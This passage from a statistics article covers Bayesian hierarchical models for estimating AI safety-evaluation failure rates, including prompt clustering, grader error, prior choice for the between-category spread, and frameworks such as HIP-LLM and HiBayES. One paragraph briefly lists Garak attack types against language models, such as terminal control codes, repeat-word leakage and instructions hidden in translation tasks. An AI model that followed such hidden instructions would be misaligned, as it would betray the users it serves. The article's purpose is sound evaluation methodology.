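The prompt effect also changes how to calculate the category's failure rate. Converting $\mu + u_i$ back to a probability gives the rate for a typical prompt, which can be much lower than the average over all prompts and so understate the risk. For example, if a typical prompt fails 1% of the time and $\tau = 2$, the average is about 4.4%, because a minority of prompts cause most of the failures.

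It is better still to collect more prompts. If new prompts cost nothing, one run of each gives the most precise estimate. When they are expensive, the formula from Zhou and colleagues for the best number of runs per prompt can be written as

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of a run}}}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$ and a new prompt costs as much as 25 runs, the best choice is to run each prompt five times. They suggest estimating the correlation with a pilot of two or three runs per prompt, then spending the rest of the budget on new prompts.

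Repeated runs are valuable when results on individual prompts matter. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini refuses 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, and the model refused 98 of the requests. They then ran each prompt up to 50 times with random sampling, as in ordinary use, and calculated a separate beta posterior for each prompt's refusal rate. From these posteriors, they estimated that the model refuses only about 94 of the prompts more than 95% of the time.

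Some of that gap may come from the limited number of runs. With a flat prior, a prompt that the model refused in all 50 runs still has a 7% chance of a true refusal rate below 95%. More worryingly, a later version of the analysis found a 90% probability that at least one prompt's refusal rate was below 2%. Someone who kept repeating such a prompt would get a harmful answer almost every time, and a single category average would hide this.

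Longjohn and colleagues treated the 100 prompts as a fixed set and didn't pool them. They suggest a hierarchical model of the prompts as future work, which would let evaluators draw conclusions about harmful requests that aren't in the benchmark.

### Prompts that are nearly the same

Prompts with different wording can also overlap. AIR-Bench, for example, has about three versions of each base prompt. If the results for any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, and the 18 prompts in one of its finest categories carry as much information as nine independent prompts. The evaluator knows which AIR-Bench prompts belong together and can add an effect for each base prompt. Many other benchmarks don't record these groups, so the evaluator has to infer them from the text.

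Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, do this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. (Embeddings can also help to decide which categories are neighbours, but here they group the prompts inside a category.) The method has four steps:

1. Give the number of clusters a broad prior, centred on about half the number of prompts.
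2. For each possible number of clusters, group the prompts by repeatedly merging the most similar ones.
3. Assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same probability of failure, with a flat prior, and calculate how well each grouping explains the observed failures.
4. Estimate the overall failure rate as the plain average of the cluster rates, with more weight on the groupings that explain the data better.

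The last step means that 20 near-copies of one prompt together count no more than a single unusual prompt. This is sensible if the copies are an accident of how someone built the benchmark, but a mistake if they are there because real users make that request more often.

They tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. The attacks are meant to make a model print control codes that disrupt a computer terminal, leak other text when told to repeat a word forever, follow instructions hidden in a translation task, or write code that uses JavaScript packages that don't exist. Each set had between 36 and 64 prompts, and each prompt ran 25 times on two models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B.

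Clustering reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. It was usually about as accurate as a model that used human-labelled clusters, and sometimes more accurate on the terminal-code attacks. The inferred clusters contained 1.3 to 5.6 prompts on average. At 5.6 prompts per cluster, a category with 56 prompts would have only about ten independent ones.

These gains may not carry over to current systems. Pythia-2.8B dates from 2023 and Mamba-2.8B from 2024, and both are much smaller than the models that safety evaluators now test. Garak's attacks are also unusually repetitive. On a measure of clustering where 0.5 means no structure, the four Garak sets scored between 0.73 and 0.88, while three sets of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark scored between 0.61 and 0.66.

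The error reduction is also better evidence about predictions for individual prompts than about failure rates for whole categories. Llewellyn and colleagues split the data so that the held-out prompts came from the same human-labelled clusters as the prompts used for fitting. A model that accounts for near-copies has an advantage in this test even if its estimate of the overall failure rate is no more accurate.

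For Mamba's results on the terminal-code attacks, the standard interval for the failure rate was 22% to 40%, and the clustered model's was 24% to 28%. The second interval is narrower even though the clustered model finds fewer independent prompts, probably because it averages over the clusters in the benchmark and ignores the uncertainty about which other clusters could have been included. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new kinds of attack would need to give the cluster rates a shared distribution, as a hierarchical model does for categories.

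### Why pooling can't remove grading errors

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows which trials failed. In practice an automated grader usually decides, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it catches, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the expected observed rate is

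$$\text{sensitivity}\times p \;+\; \text{false-positive rate}\times(1-p).$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for accuracy benchmarks. Grading errors distort the observed rate particularly strongly when failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The observed rate is then $0.9 \times 1\% + 2\% \times 99\%$, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded failures are false alarms. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the observed rate rises only to 3.8%.

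More trials would bring the observed rate closer to 2.9% rather than the true rate. Pooling doesn't correct this, because it averages rates that all contain the error. If every category has a true rate of 1% and the same grader, the shared mean will also be about 2.9%. The pooled intervals will be narrower than the separate ones, so they will be more likely to exclude the true rate.

Asking the grader to repeat its verdict doesn't help much either, because a grader that misreads a response once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect formula,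 ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader for transaction agents that caught about a fifth of the known types of problem and flagged nothing in one batch. A clean result from such a grader is weak evidence of safety. With a grader like this, the 5.8% upper limit for identity fraud in the invented data would apply only to the observed failure rate. If the grader catches one failure in five, the upper limit on the true rate is 29%.

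### Graders that err more in some categories

If a grader makes the same errors everywhere, the categories stay in the right order on average. But graders can be much worse in some categories than in others, which creates false differences between the observed rates. Suppose two categories both have a true rate of 1% and the grader's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its false-positive rate is 2% in one and 10% in the other. The observed rates will be about 2.9% and 10.8%. With 1,000 trials in each category and $k = 40$, the own-data weight is 96%, so pooling leaves nearly all of the false difference in place. A model that estimates the between-category spread will also overestimate it and then shrink the other categories too little.

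A study from Microsoft found a difference of about this size. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels on 1,250 responses from gpt-4 and gpt-5.1. People and the grader both checked every response for four kinds of harm. For two of them, the results were:

| | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to people | 33 (2.6%) | 58 (4.6%) |
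| Flagged by the grader | 139 (11.1%) | 47 (3.8%) |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 41% |
| False-positive rate | 9.7% | 1.9% |

Human labellers found more harmful sexual content than violence, but the grader flagged almost three times as many responses for violence as for sexual content. With 1,250 responses per category, shrinkage would barely change these rates, and a team relying on the grader would work on the wrong problem first. Across all four categories, many false alarms came from safe text that mentioned something related to harm, including refusals and advice about getting help in a crisis. The human labels aren't perfect, since one person labelled more than half of the responses alone, and most harmful responses were at the lowest level of severity, where judgements are hardest. But labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

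Graders with similar overall rates can still differ by category. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, three automated graders flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses on average, but each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. Errors can also change with the style of the prompts. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven graders with reference labels in seven categories of Chinese safety questions. Disagreement with the labels rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of grader and category when the questions were transformed. A jailbreak test could therefore produce different false differences between categories than an ordinary safety test, even with the same grader.

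Evaluators can correct the rates using a sample that people have also labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes, but one correction may not suit every category. Fiedler measured sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for random guessing, for a grader that judged whether answers to exam questions were correct. For one model's answers, the figure was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. The figure also varied between models, and in one comparison a shared correction made the better model look worse with high apparent confidence. Safety evaluators therefore need some human labels from each category before they can treat a difference in observed rates as a difference in the system's behaviour.

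## Choosing priors for the average rate and the spread between categories

A full Bayes analysis with the logit-normal model needs a prior on the average logit $\mu$ and a prior on the between-category spread $\sigma$. When there are only a handful of categories or very few failures, as is often the case in safety evaluations, the prior on $\sigma$ can largely determine how much the model pools.

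### What sigma means in failure rates

$\sigma$ is easier to interpret when converted into failure rates. If a typical category has a failure rate of 5%, its logit is −2.94. With $\sigma = 1$, 95% of categories have logits within 1.96 of that, so their failure rates are between about 0.7% and 27%.

| $\sigma$ | Range containing 95% of categories | Chance that at least one of six categories fails more than half the time |
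|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.1% to 7.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% to 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% to 27% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 73% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.0003% to 99.9% | 86% |

A spread of 5 would be absurd for most systems, and even 2 would be surprising unless the developers had neglected some categories entirely.

Another way to judge a prior is to work out how much it implies two categories will differ. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) do this for drug effects in subgroups of patients in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*. They give the spread a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero) with scale $\phi$. The difference between two subgroups then has a median of $0.52\phi$ and a 5% chance of exceeding $3.09\phi$. On the logit scale, $\phi = 1$ means that the odds of failure in two categories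 differ by a median factor of 1.7, with a 5% chance of a factor above 22. With $\phi = 0.5$, these factors are 1.3 and 4.7.

### Why rare failures leave sigma uncertain

When failures are rare, the sampling variance of a category's logit is roughly one divided by the expected number of failures. A category with 1,000 trials and a true failure rate of 0.1% has one expected failure, so its sampling variance is about 1, larger than the between-category variance of 0.53 that corresponds to $k = 40$. At failure rates this low, even 1,000 trials per category may be too few to estimate how much the categories differ.

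Categories with no failures are particularly uninformative about large values of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were very large, nearly every true rate would be close to 0% or 100%, and a category would have about a 50% chance of producing no failures. That chance stays near 50% as $\sigma$ increases further, so a category with no failures can't rule out any large value.

Small values of $\sigma$ are hard to exclude too. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that the likelihood never falls to zero as $\sigma$ approaches zero, because chance alone could always have produced the observed differences. The prior therefore has to constrain both very small and very large values of $\sigma$.

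### When maximum likelihood returns zero

An evaluator could try to avoid choosing a prior for $\sigma$ by using the value with the highest likelihood, as empirical Bayes does. With few categories, that value is often exactly zero. The model then gives every category the same rate, which is complete pooling.

The six invented categories come close to this. With the average held at 5%, the likelihood is highest at a prior strength $k$ of about 65. If payment fraud had produced five failures instead of three, the likelihood would be highest at infinite $k$, or $\sigma = 0$, and every category would get an estimate of 5%, including credential theft with its two failures in ten trials.

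*Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (2011) explains why this is common. Suppose $N$ categories have equal sampling variances and a known average, and let $w$ be the correct weight on each category's own data. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a zero estimate is

$$\Pr\big(\chi^2_N \le N(1-w)\big),$$

where $\chi^2_N$ is a chi-squared variable with $N$ degrees of freedom. For six categories, this is 19% if the correct weight is 50% and 43% if it is 20%. It rises above one half as the correct weight approaches zero.

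Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine clinical trials. According to *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017), the estimated spread was zero in 57% of a large collection of such analyses from the Cochrane Collaboration. A comparison with simulations suggested that many of those analyses had missed real differences between trials. An estimated spread of zero is therefore weak evidence that task categories have the same failure rate.

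One remedy is a penalty that keeps the estimated spread away from zero. But *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) reports that one software package's default penalty still allows an infinite estimate. A full Bayes analysis with a sensible prior avoids both problems. In an example about children's transplants in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018), maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods gave similar point estimates, but a weakly informative Bayesian analysis gave wider intervals, possibly because it accounted for uncertainty in the spread.

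### Comparing priors for sigma

The table shows what several common priors imply on the logit scale.

| Prior | Median $\sigma$ | 95th percentile | Probability that $\sigma$ is below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Half-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 18% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 16% |
| Exponential, 5% chance of exceeding 2 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 31% |
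| Uniform from 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 5% |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on $\sigma^2$ | 1.2 | 4.4 | about 0% |

For years, many analysts used an inverse-gamma($\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$) prior on $\sigma^2$ with a small $\varepsilon$, such as 0.001, which was meant to make the prior uninformative. This prior made computation convenient, and the examples that came with BUGS, a popular Bayesian program, used it.

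Gelman objects that when $\sigma$ might be small, the results depend on the analyst's choice of $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the prior puts more and more probability near $\sigma = 0$, where the likelihood can't counteract it.

He illustrates this with the effects of coaching on SAT scores in eight schools. Under a uniform prior on $\sigma$, the data supported any spread from 0 to about 20 points. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior concentrated the posterior for $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 5 points and so shrank the schools' estimates much more. This posterior closely matched the prior, so the data had barely contributed. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.001$ distorted the results even more.

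On the logit scale, the same inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior would usually cause the opposite error. It gives only a 2% chance that $\sigma$ is below 0.5, so it would prevent heavy pooling even if the categories were nearly identical. A prior meant to be neutral can therefore lead to too much or too little pooling, depending on the units.

*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) is more favourable to inverse-gamma priors. In its simulations, half-t priors usually estimated the spread with less bias, but inverse-gamma priors generally had similar coverage with shorter intervals. Gelman's criticism applies most strongly to the near-zero default settings, and an inverse-gamma prior chosen carefully for the problem may work well.

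Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on $\sigma$ unless there are fewer than about five groups. When he kept only three of the eight schools, the uniform prior allowed implausibly large spreads, which would lead to too little shrinkage. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of those spreads. The half-Cauchy is the half-t with one degree of freedom and has a very long tail. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default.

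The long tail is harder to justify for failure rates. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 gives a 30% chance that $\sigma$ exceeds 2, and the first table shows how extreme such spreads are. If the data are weak, the posterior will still give them meaningful weight. A half-normal prior or a half-Cauchy with a smaller scale seems more sensible when there are few categories.

### Penalised-complexity priors

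Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, offer a general recipe for choosing a prior. It starts from the simplest version of the model, which here is $\sigma = 0$, where all categories have the same rate. It then measures how far each more complicated version departs from the simple one and lowers the prior density at a constant rate as that distance grows. For $\sigma$ this produces an exponential prior,

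$$\pi(\sigma) = \lambda e^{-\lambda\sigma}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{U}.$$

The evaluator only has to choose a large value $U$ and the probability $\alpha$ that $\sigma$ exceeds it. For instance, a 5% chance that $\sigma$ exceeds 2 gives $\lambda = 1.5$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the standard deviation of a category's effect, averaged over the prior, is about $0.31U$. The same method works for other parameters, such as the share of variation that a spatial model attributes to a neighbour graph.

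In their experiments, exponential and half-Cauchy tails gave similar results, while half-normal tails did badly when the true model was moderately complex. This is a reason not to make a half-normal prior too narrow.

Simpson and colleagues also object to any prior whose density is zero at $\sigma = 0$, because such a prior makes the model fit differences between categories even when there are none. All the usual inverse-gamma priors have this property. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity" by Simpson et al. (2017)*, reply that notions like the "base model" lack a precise mathematical definition, so it's unclear how far the principles extend beyond particular examples.

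A safety evaluator might worry that complete pooling is dangerous to favour. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) argue in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* that overestimating the spread is often less harmful than underestimating it, because it moves the analysis towards separate estimates. This is a good argument when the main concern is that pooling will hide a category with a high failure rate. A half-normal prior with scale 1 on the spread is a reasonable starting point for failure rates, since it allows near-complete pooling without strongly favouring it.

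### The prior on the average rate

With 24 failures in 520 trials, the data determine the average rate fairly well, so the prior on $\mu$ matters little. It matters more if the system almost never fails.

If there had been no failures in the 520 trials, the likelihood would keep rising as $\mu$ fell towards minus infinity, so a flat prior on $\mu$ wouldn't produce a valid posterior. A very wide normal prior would, but it puts most of its weight on extreme failure rates. With mean 0 and standard deviation 10, it gives a 65% chance that the typical failure rate is below 1% or above 99%.

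Sensible priors can give very different estimates from the same data. If we assume one common rate for simplicity, Beta(½, ½) gives an estimate of 0.10% after 520 trials with no failures, while a prior based on an earlier system that failed in 5 of 100 trials gives 0.8%, eight times as high. Further analysis of the 520 trials cannot determine which estimate is right, because that depends on whether the new system resembles the old one.

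*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses outside results more cautiously. It predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark by centring a beta prior on public results and fixing the prior's weight at two imaginary trials. An evaluator could do the same for an average failure rate. The outside results would then influence the estimate when there are almost no trials, but the system's own results would soon outweigh them.

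### Simulating failure rates before fitting

Choosing priors puts some people off Bayesian methods altogether. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package for AI evaluations that uses frequentist methods, partly because users can find priors hard to construct. Simulation makes the job easier, because the evaluator can judge failure rates instead of parameters. Statisticians call this a *prior predictive simulation*:

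1. Draw one value of $\mu$ and one of $\sigma$ from their priors.
2. Draw an effect $u_i$ for each category and convert $\mu + u_i$ to a failure rate.
3. Draw a number of failures for each category, using the planned number of trials.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and look for results that could hardly happen.

Two useful checks are how often the worst category fails more than half the time and how often the whole evaluation has no failures. For example, a typical rate of 5% with $\sigma = 5$ implies that 28% of categories fail more than half the time and another 21% fail less than once in 1,000 trials. Anyone who knows the system would probably reject that.

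A more believable choice is a normal prior for $\mu$ with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, which puts the typical rate between 0.7% and 26% with 95% probability. It works well with a half-normal prior for $\sigma$. The priors should exclude absurd results without being tuned to match the expected ones, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing the data.

### A sensitivity analysis for credential theft

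When several priors are plausible, we should repeat the analysis with each. The following table does this for credential theft, which had two failures in ten trials. It keeps the prior mean at 5% and varies the prior strength $k$. The last column shows how well each $k$ explains the results in all six categories, relative to the best $k$.

| $k$ | Roughly equivalent $\sigma$ | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% | Relative likelihood |
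|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 12.5% | 2.3% to 30% | 57% | 38% |
| 20 | 1.03 | 10.0% | 2.2% to 23% | 43% | 72% |
| 40 | 0.73 | 8.0% | 2.3% to 17% | 26% | 96% |
| 80 | 0.51 | 6.7% | 2.5% to 13% | 11% | 99% |
| 160 | 0.36 | 5.9% | 2.9% to 9.9% | 2% | 90% |

The data give little reason to prefer any value of $k$ from 20 to 160, but over that range the probability that the true rate exceeds 10% falls from 43% to 2%. If the team investigated any category with more than a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, the decision would depend on the prior. Running more trials on credential theft would help much more than debating $k$ further.

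The estimate for fake reviews, which had no failures in ten trials, moves the other way, rising from 2.5% at $k = 10$ to 4.7% at $k = 160$. Assuming a larger spread is therefore not the cautious choice for every category. At $k = 40$, raising the prior mean from 2% to 10% also raises the estimate for fake reviews, from 1.6% to 8%.

In a full Bayes analysis, the simplest check is to halve and double the scale of the prior on $\sigma$. Röver and colleagues suggest comparing priors that differ in scale because a prior that puts more weight on larger spreads predictably leads to a posterior that does too.

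### HIP-LLM and sets of priors

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) builds the sensitivity analysis into the model. The evaluator specifies a set of priors, and the framework, HIP-LLM, returns the range of results they allow. For instance, with a prior mean between 3% and 8% and a prior strength between 20 and 65, the estimate for credential theft would range from 5.3% to 12%.

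HIP-LLM models success rates at three levels: the AI system, domains such as coding and reasoning, and subdomains within each domain. It pools subdomains in the same domain by giving them a shared beta distribution, and it treats different domains as independent. The mean of each beta distribution has a Beta($a$, $b$) prior, and its strength has a gamma prior with mean $c/d$. The evaluator gives an interval for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the program repeats the analysis for many combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. It then averages the subdomains, weighted by how often users are expected to need each one.

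These intervals can include priors that the assessor would reject. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate an assessor's belief that a system succeeds 80% to 90% of the time into $a$ between 8 and 18 and $b$ between 2 and 4, but $a = 8$ with $b = 4$ gives a mean of 67%. A prior predictive simulation would reveal the mismatch.

The framework was tested on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, all of which measure accuracy rather than safety. Changing $a$ and $b$ shifted the results, while changing $c$ and $d$ mainly made the ranges wider or narrower. Each domain had only two subdomains, so the data provided very little information about how strongly to pool.

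In a simulation with a true overall success rate of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 trials per subdomain, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct usage weights. Its widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. Separate estimates with flat priors gave 57.8% and an interval from 54.9% to 60.6%. The choice of prior therefore changed the central estimate by less than a percentage point, much less than the sampling uncertainty. A small effect is expected with so many trials and an average over subdomains, so this result is weak evidence about how much the prior matters for a single category with ten trials.

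The simulation with ten times as much data is less trustworthy. In two of its three comparisons, HIP-LLM reports medians that lie below their 90% intervals, which is impossible if both are correct.

### Making the sampler work

Even with good priors, hierarchical models can be hard to compute. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler explores the possible values of $\mu$, $\sigma$ and all the category effects in small steps. The effects can vary widely when $\sigma$ is large but must all be close to zero when $\sigma$ is, so the region the sampler has to explore is shaped like a funnel. Steps that suit the wide part are too big for the neck, so the sampler may rarely visit small values of $\sigma$. The analysis then overestimates the spread and pools too little.

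The usual solution is the *non-centred* form of the model. Instead of drawing each effect from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, it draws a standardised effect and multiplies:

$$u_i = \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, 1).$$

This is the same model with the same priors, but before the data come in, the distribution of the $z_i$ doesn't depend on $\sigma$. That removes most of the funnel when the data are sparse. Gelman describes a closely related trick that writes each effect as a product of two unknown quantities and makes the sampler converge faster. If every category has a lot of data, the original form often works better, because the data fix each $u_i$, so changing $\sigma$ forces every $z_i$ to change too.

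The beta-binomial model avoids the problem because the category rates can be averaged out exactly. Only the prior mean and strength remain, and evaluators can try a grid of values for them, as HIP-LLM does. For the logit-normal model, evaluators should run several chains from different starting points and check that they agree, especially about small values of $\sigma$.

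## Pooling along a taxonomy or shared attributes

If the model treats categories as exchangeable, it pulls the estimate for fake reviews towards an average that mostly reflects malware, phishing and payment fraud. Evaluators usually know more about the categories than this model assumes. Many safety benchmarks come with a taxonomy that groups categories into broader families. A chatbot may well fail at similar rates across a family, because the same training examples and refusal policies cover all of it. A hierarchical model can therefore pull each category's estimate towards its family's average.

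### The nested model

In a nested model, a category's logit is the overall average plus one effect for each level of the taxonomy:

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \mu + \sum_{r=1}^{R} v^{(r)}_{g_r(i)}, \qquad v^{(r)}_{g} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_r^2).$$

Here $g_r(i)$ is the group that contains category $i$ at level $r$, and the last level, $R$, consists of the categories themselves. AIR-Bench has four layers, so the logit for one of its 314 most specific categories would be the sum of $\mu$, three effects shared with other categories, and one effect of its own.

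Each level has its own spread $\sigma_r$, which the model estimates from the data. If the groups at some level hardly differ, their spread will be close to zero and the level will have almost no effect on the estimates. Including an unhelpful level therefore does little harm, as long as it has enough groups to estimate the spread. AIR-Bench has only four groups at its top level, which provide very little information about their spread, so the prior would largely determine it.

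With just two levels, we can write $\sigma_F$ for the spread between families and $\sigma$ for the spread between categories within a family. The logits of two categories in the same family then have a correlation of

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma^2},$$

and those of two categories in different families have a correlation of zero. If $\sigma_F$ is zero, we are back to the exchangeable model.

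The weight on a category's own data follows the same formula as before, but the rest of the weight now goes to the family average, which is itself pulled somewhat towards $\mu$. In calculating the family average, the model weights each category by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 + s_i^2}.$$

A category with a million trials has almost no sampling variance $s_i^2$, but its weight still can't exceed $1/\sigma^2$, because it is only one example from its family.

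### Family means in the six-category example

The six invented categories divide fairly naturally into technical attacks (malware, phishing and credential theft) and fraud (payment fraud, identity fraud and fake reviews). The technical family has 21 failures in 310 trials, or 6.8%, and the fraud family has 3 in 210, or 1.4%. Suppose a nested model pulls these rates slightly together, to family means of 6.5% and 1.5%. If we keep the prior strength at $k = 40$, each category's own data have the same weight as before, and only the mean toward which its estimate shrinks changes.

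| Category | Failures / trials | Pooled towards 5% | Pooled towards family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: malware | 12 / 200 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| B: phishing | 7 / 100 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| C: credential theft | 2 / 10 | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| D: payment fraud | 3 / 150 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| E: identity fraud | 0 / 50 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| F: fake reviews | 0 / 10 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

The estimate for fake reviews changes the most. It was well above the estimate for payment fraud and is now below it, although the team hasn't run any more trials. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate for fake reviews also falls, from about 9% to 4.3%. As before, nearly all of this precision comes from the prior, which gave a limit of 5.4% before the team tested any requests for fake reviews.

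The result also depends on how we assign categories to families. Phishing is both a technical attack and a kind of fraud. If we move it to the second family, that family's raw rate rises to 3.2%, and using this as the family mean gives an estimate of 2.6% for fake reviews, more than double the previous one. The evaluator should therefore fix the families before looking at the results. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily group the categories with low rates and then treat the low family mean as evidence.

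The table looks more certain than it should, partly because we treated the family means as known, and three categories can't determine a family mean very well. Malware supplies 65% of the first family's trials but, by the formula above, gets only about 48% of the weight in the family's average. That average has a standard error of 0.49 on the logit scale, so the family mean, which we put at 6.5%, could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 15%. Even unlimited trials in all three categories would only narrow this range to between 3% and 13%.

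We also left $k$ at 40. If families explain some of the variation, categories within a family differ less than categories in general, and $k$ should be larger. Doubling it to 80 brings the estimate for credential theft back down to 8.0%, the same as with a single mean.

Grouping categories by family can also mislead. A nested model would pull AIR-Bench's rates for hate speech about age and hate speech about genetic information towards each other, because the two categories share a parent. With so few prompts in each category, this pooling could hide much of the gap between them.

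### HiBayES

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, fits nested models like this one to evaluation results. Luettgau and colleagues provide it as a Python package that reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The user specifies one or more models, and the package fits them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, checks that the chains agree, and compares how well the models are likely to predict new data.

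One of its worked examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four accuracy benchmarks. Two of them, MBPP and DS-1000, test coding, with 257 and 1,000 questions. The other two, BoolQ and RACE-H, test reasoning, with 3,270 and 3,498. The nested model has three levels:

1. Each AI system has an overall ability, drawn from a distribution shared by both systems.
2. Each system's ability in coding and in reasoning varies around its overall ability.
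3. Its ability on each benchmark varies around its ability in that domain.

On DS-1000, the fitted model gives 95% intervals of 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, the intervals are 75% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% to 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore did better on both benchmarks, with a larger lead on DS-1000.

The example explains the method well but is a weak test of pooling, because with this much data pooling has almost no effect. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors are narrower than the model's intervals and could lead to overconfidence. However, standard error bars extend only one standard error on each side of the estimate, while a 95% interval extends about two. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 37%, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 34% to 40%, the same as the model's.

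It matters more in another of their examples, which estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates 47% accuracy in coding and 84% in reasoning. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two accuracies. That estimate reflects a different definition of overall performance as much as a better measurement of it. An evaluator who knows how often users make each kind of request should weight the domains by those frequencies instead.

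Anyone who reuses the published code for safety data should change the priors. In the nested example, every spread has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on the logit scale, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. At a failure rate of 5%, a spread of 0.2 corresponds to a prior strength of more than 500 trials. With $k = 500$ and a prior mean of 5%, two failures in ten trials would raise the estimate for credential theft only to 5.3%. Overcoming such a prior is possible with thousands of benchmark questions.

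A tree also can't treat both the system and the benchmark as shared attributes, because one grouping has to come first. If results are grouped by system first, Claude's result on DS-1000 informs the estimate of Claude's coding ability, but GPT-4o's result on DS-1000 doesn't directly inform that estimate. Yet both systems answered the same questions, and a benchmark that is hard for one is probably hard for the other.

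### Attributes that set the target

The alternative is to describe each category by its attributes and let a regression predict its failure rate. If $a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots$ are the attributes of category $i$, the model is

$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \mu + \beta_1 a_{i1} + \beta_2 a_{i2} + \dots + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2).$$

An attribute might be whether a harmful answer needs technical detail, whether the prompts use a jailbreak, or how often the previous version of the system failed in the same category. As in Fay and Herriot's income estimates, the model pulls each raw rate towards the regression's prediction. Attributes that predict failure well leave a smaller spread $\sigma$, so the model pools more strongly and towards a better target. The regression can also predict the failure rate of a category with no trials.

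Attributes don't have to form a tree. A test might combine 12 hazards with three languages and two styles of attack, which makes 72 categories. A French prompt about weapons shares a hazard with other weapons prompts and a language with other French prompts, and a regression can use both similarities.

Most early work on this kind of pooling for AI systems came from fairness research, where small groups arise from combinations of race, age and sex. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied a system that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided patients into 32 groups and drew repeated samples of 5,000 hospital admissions from a set of about 74,000. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 admissions in the sample.

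Their regression has a coefficient for every attribute value and also one for every group, so it has more coefficients than groups. To keep it under control, they choose the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

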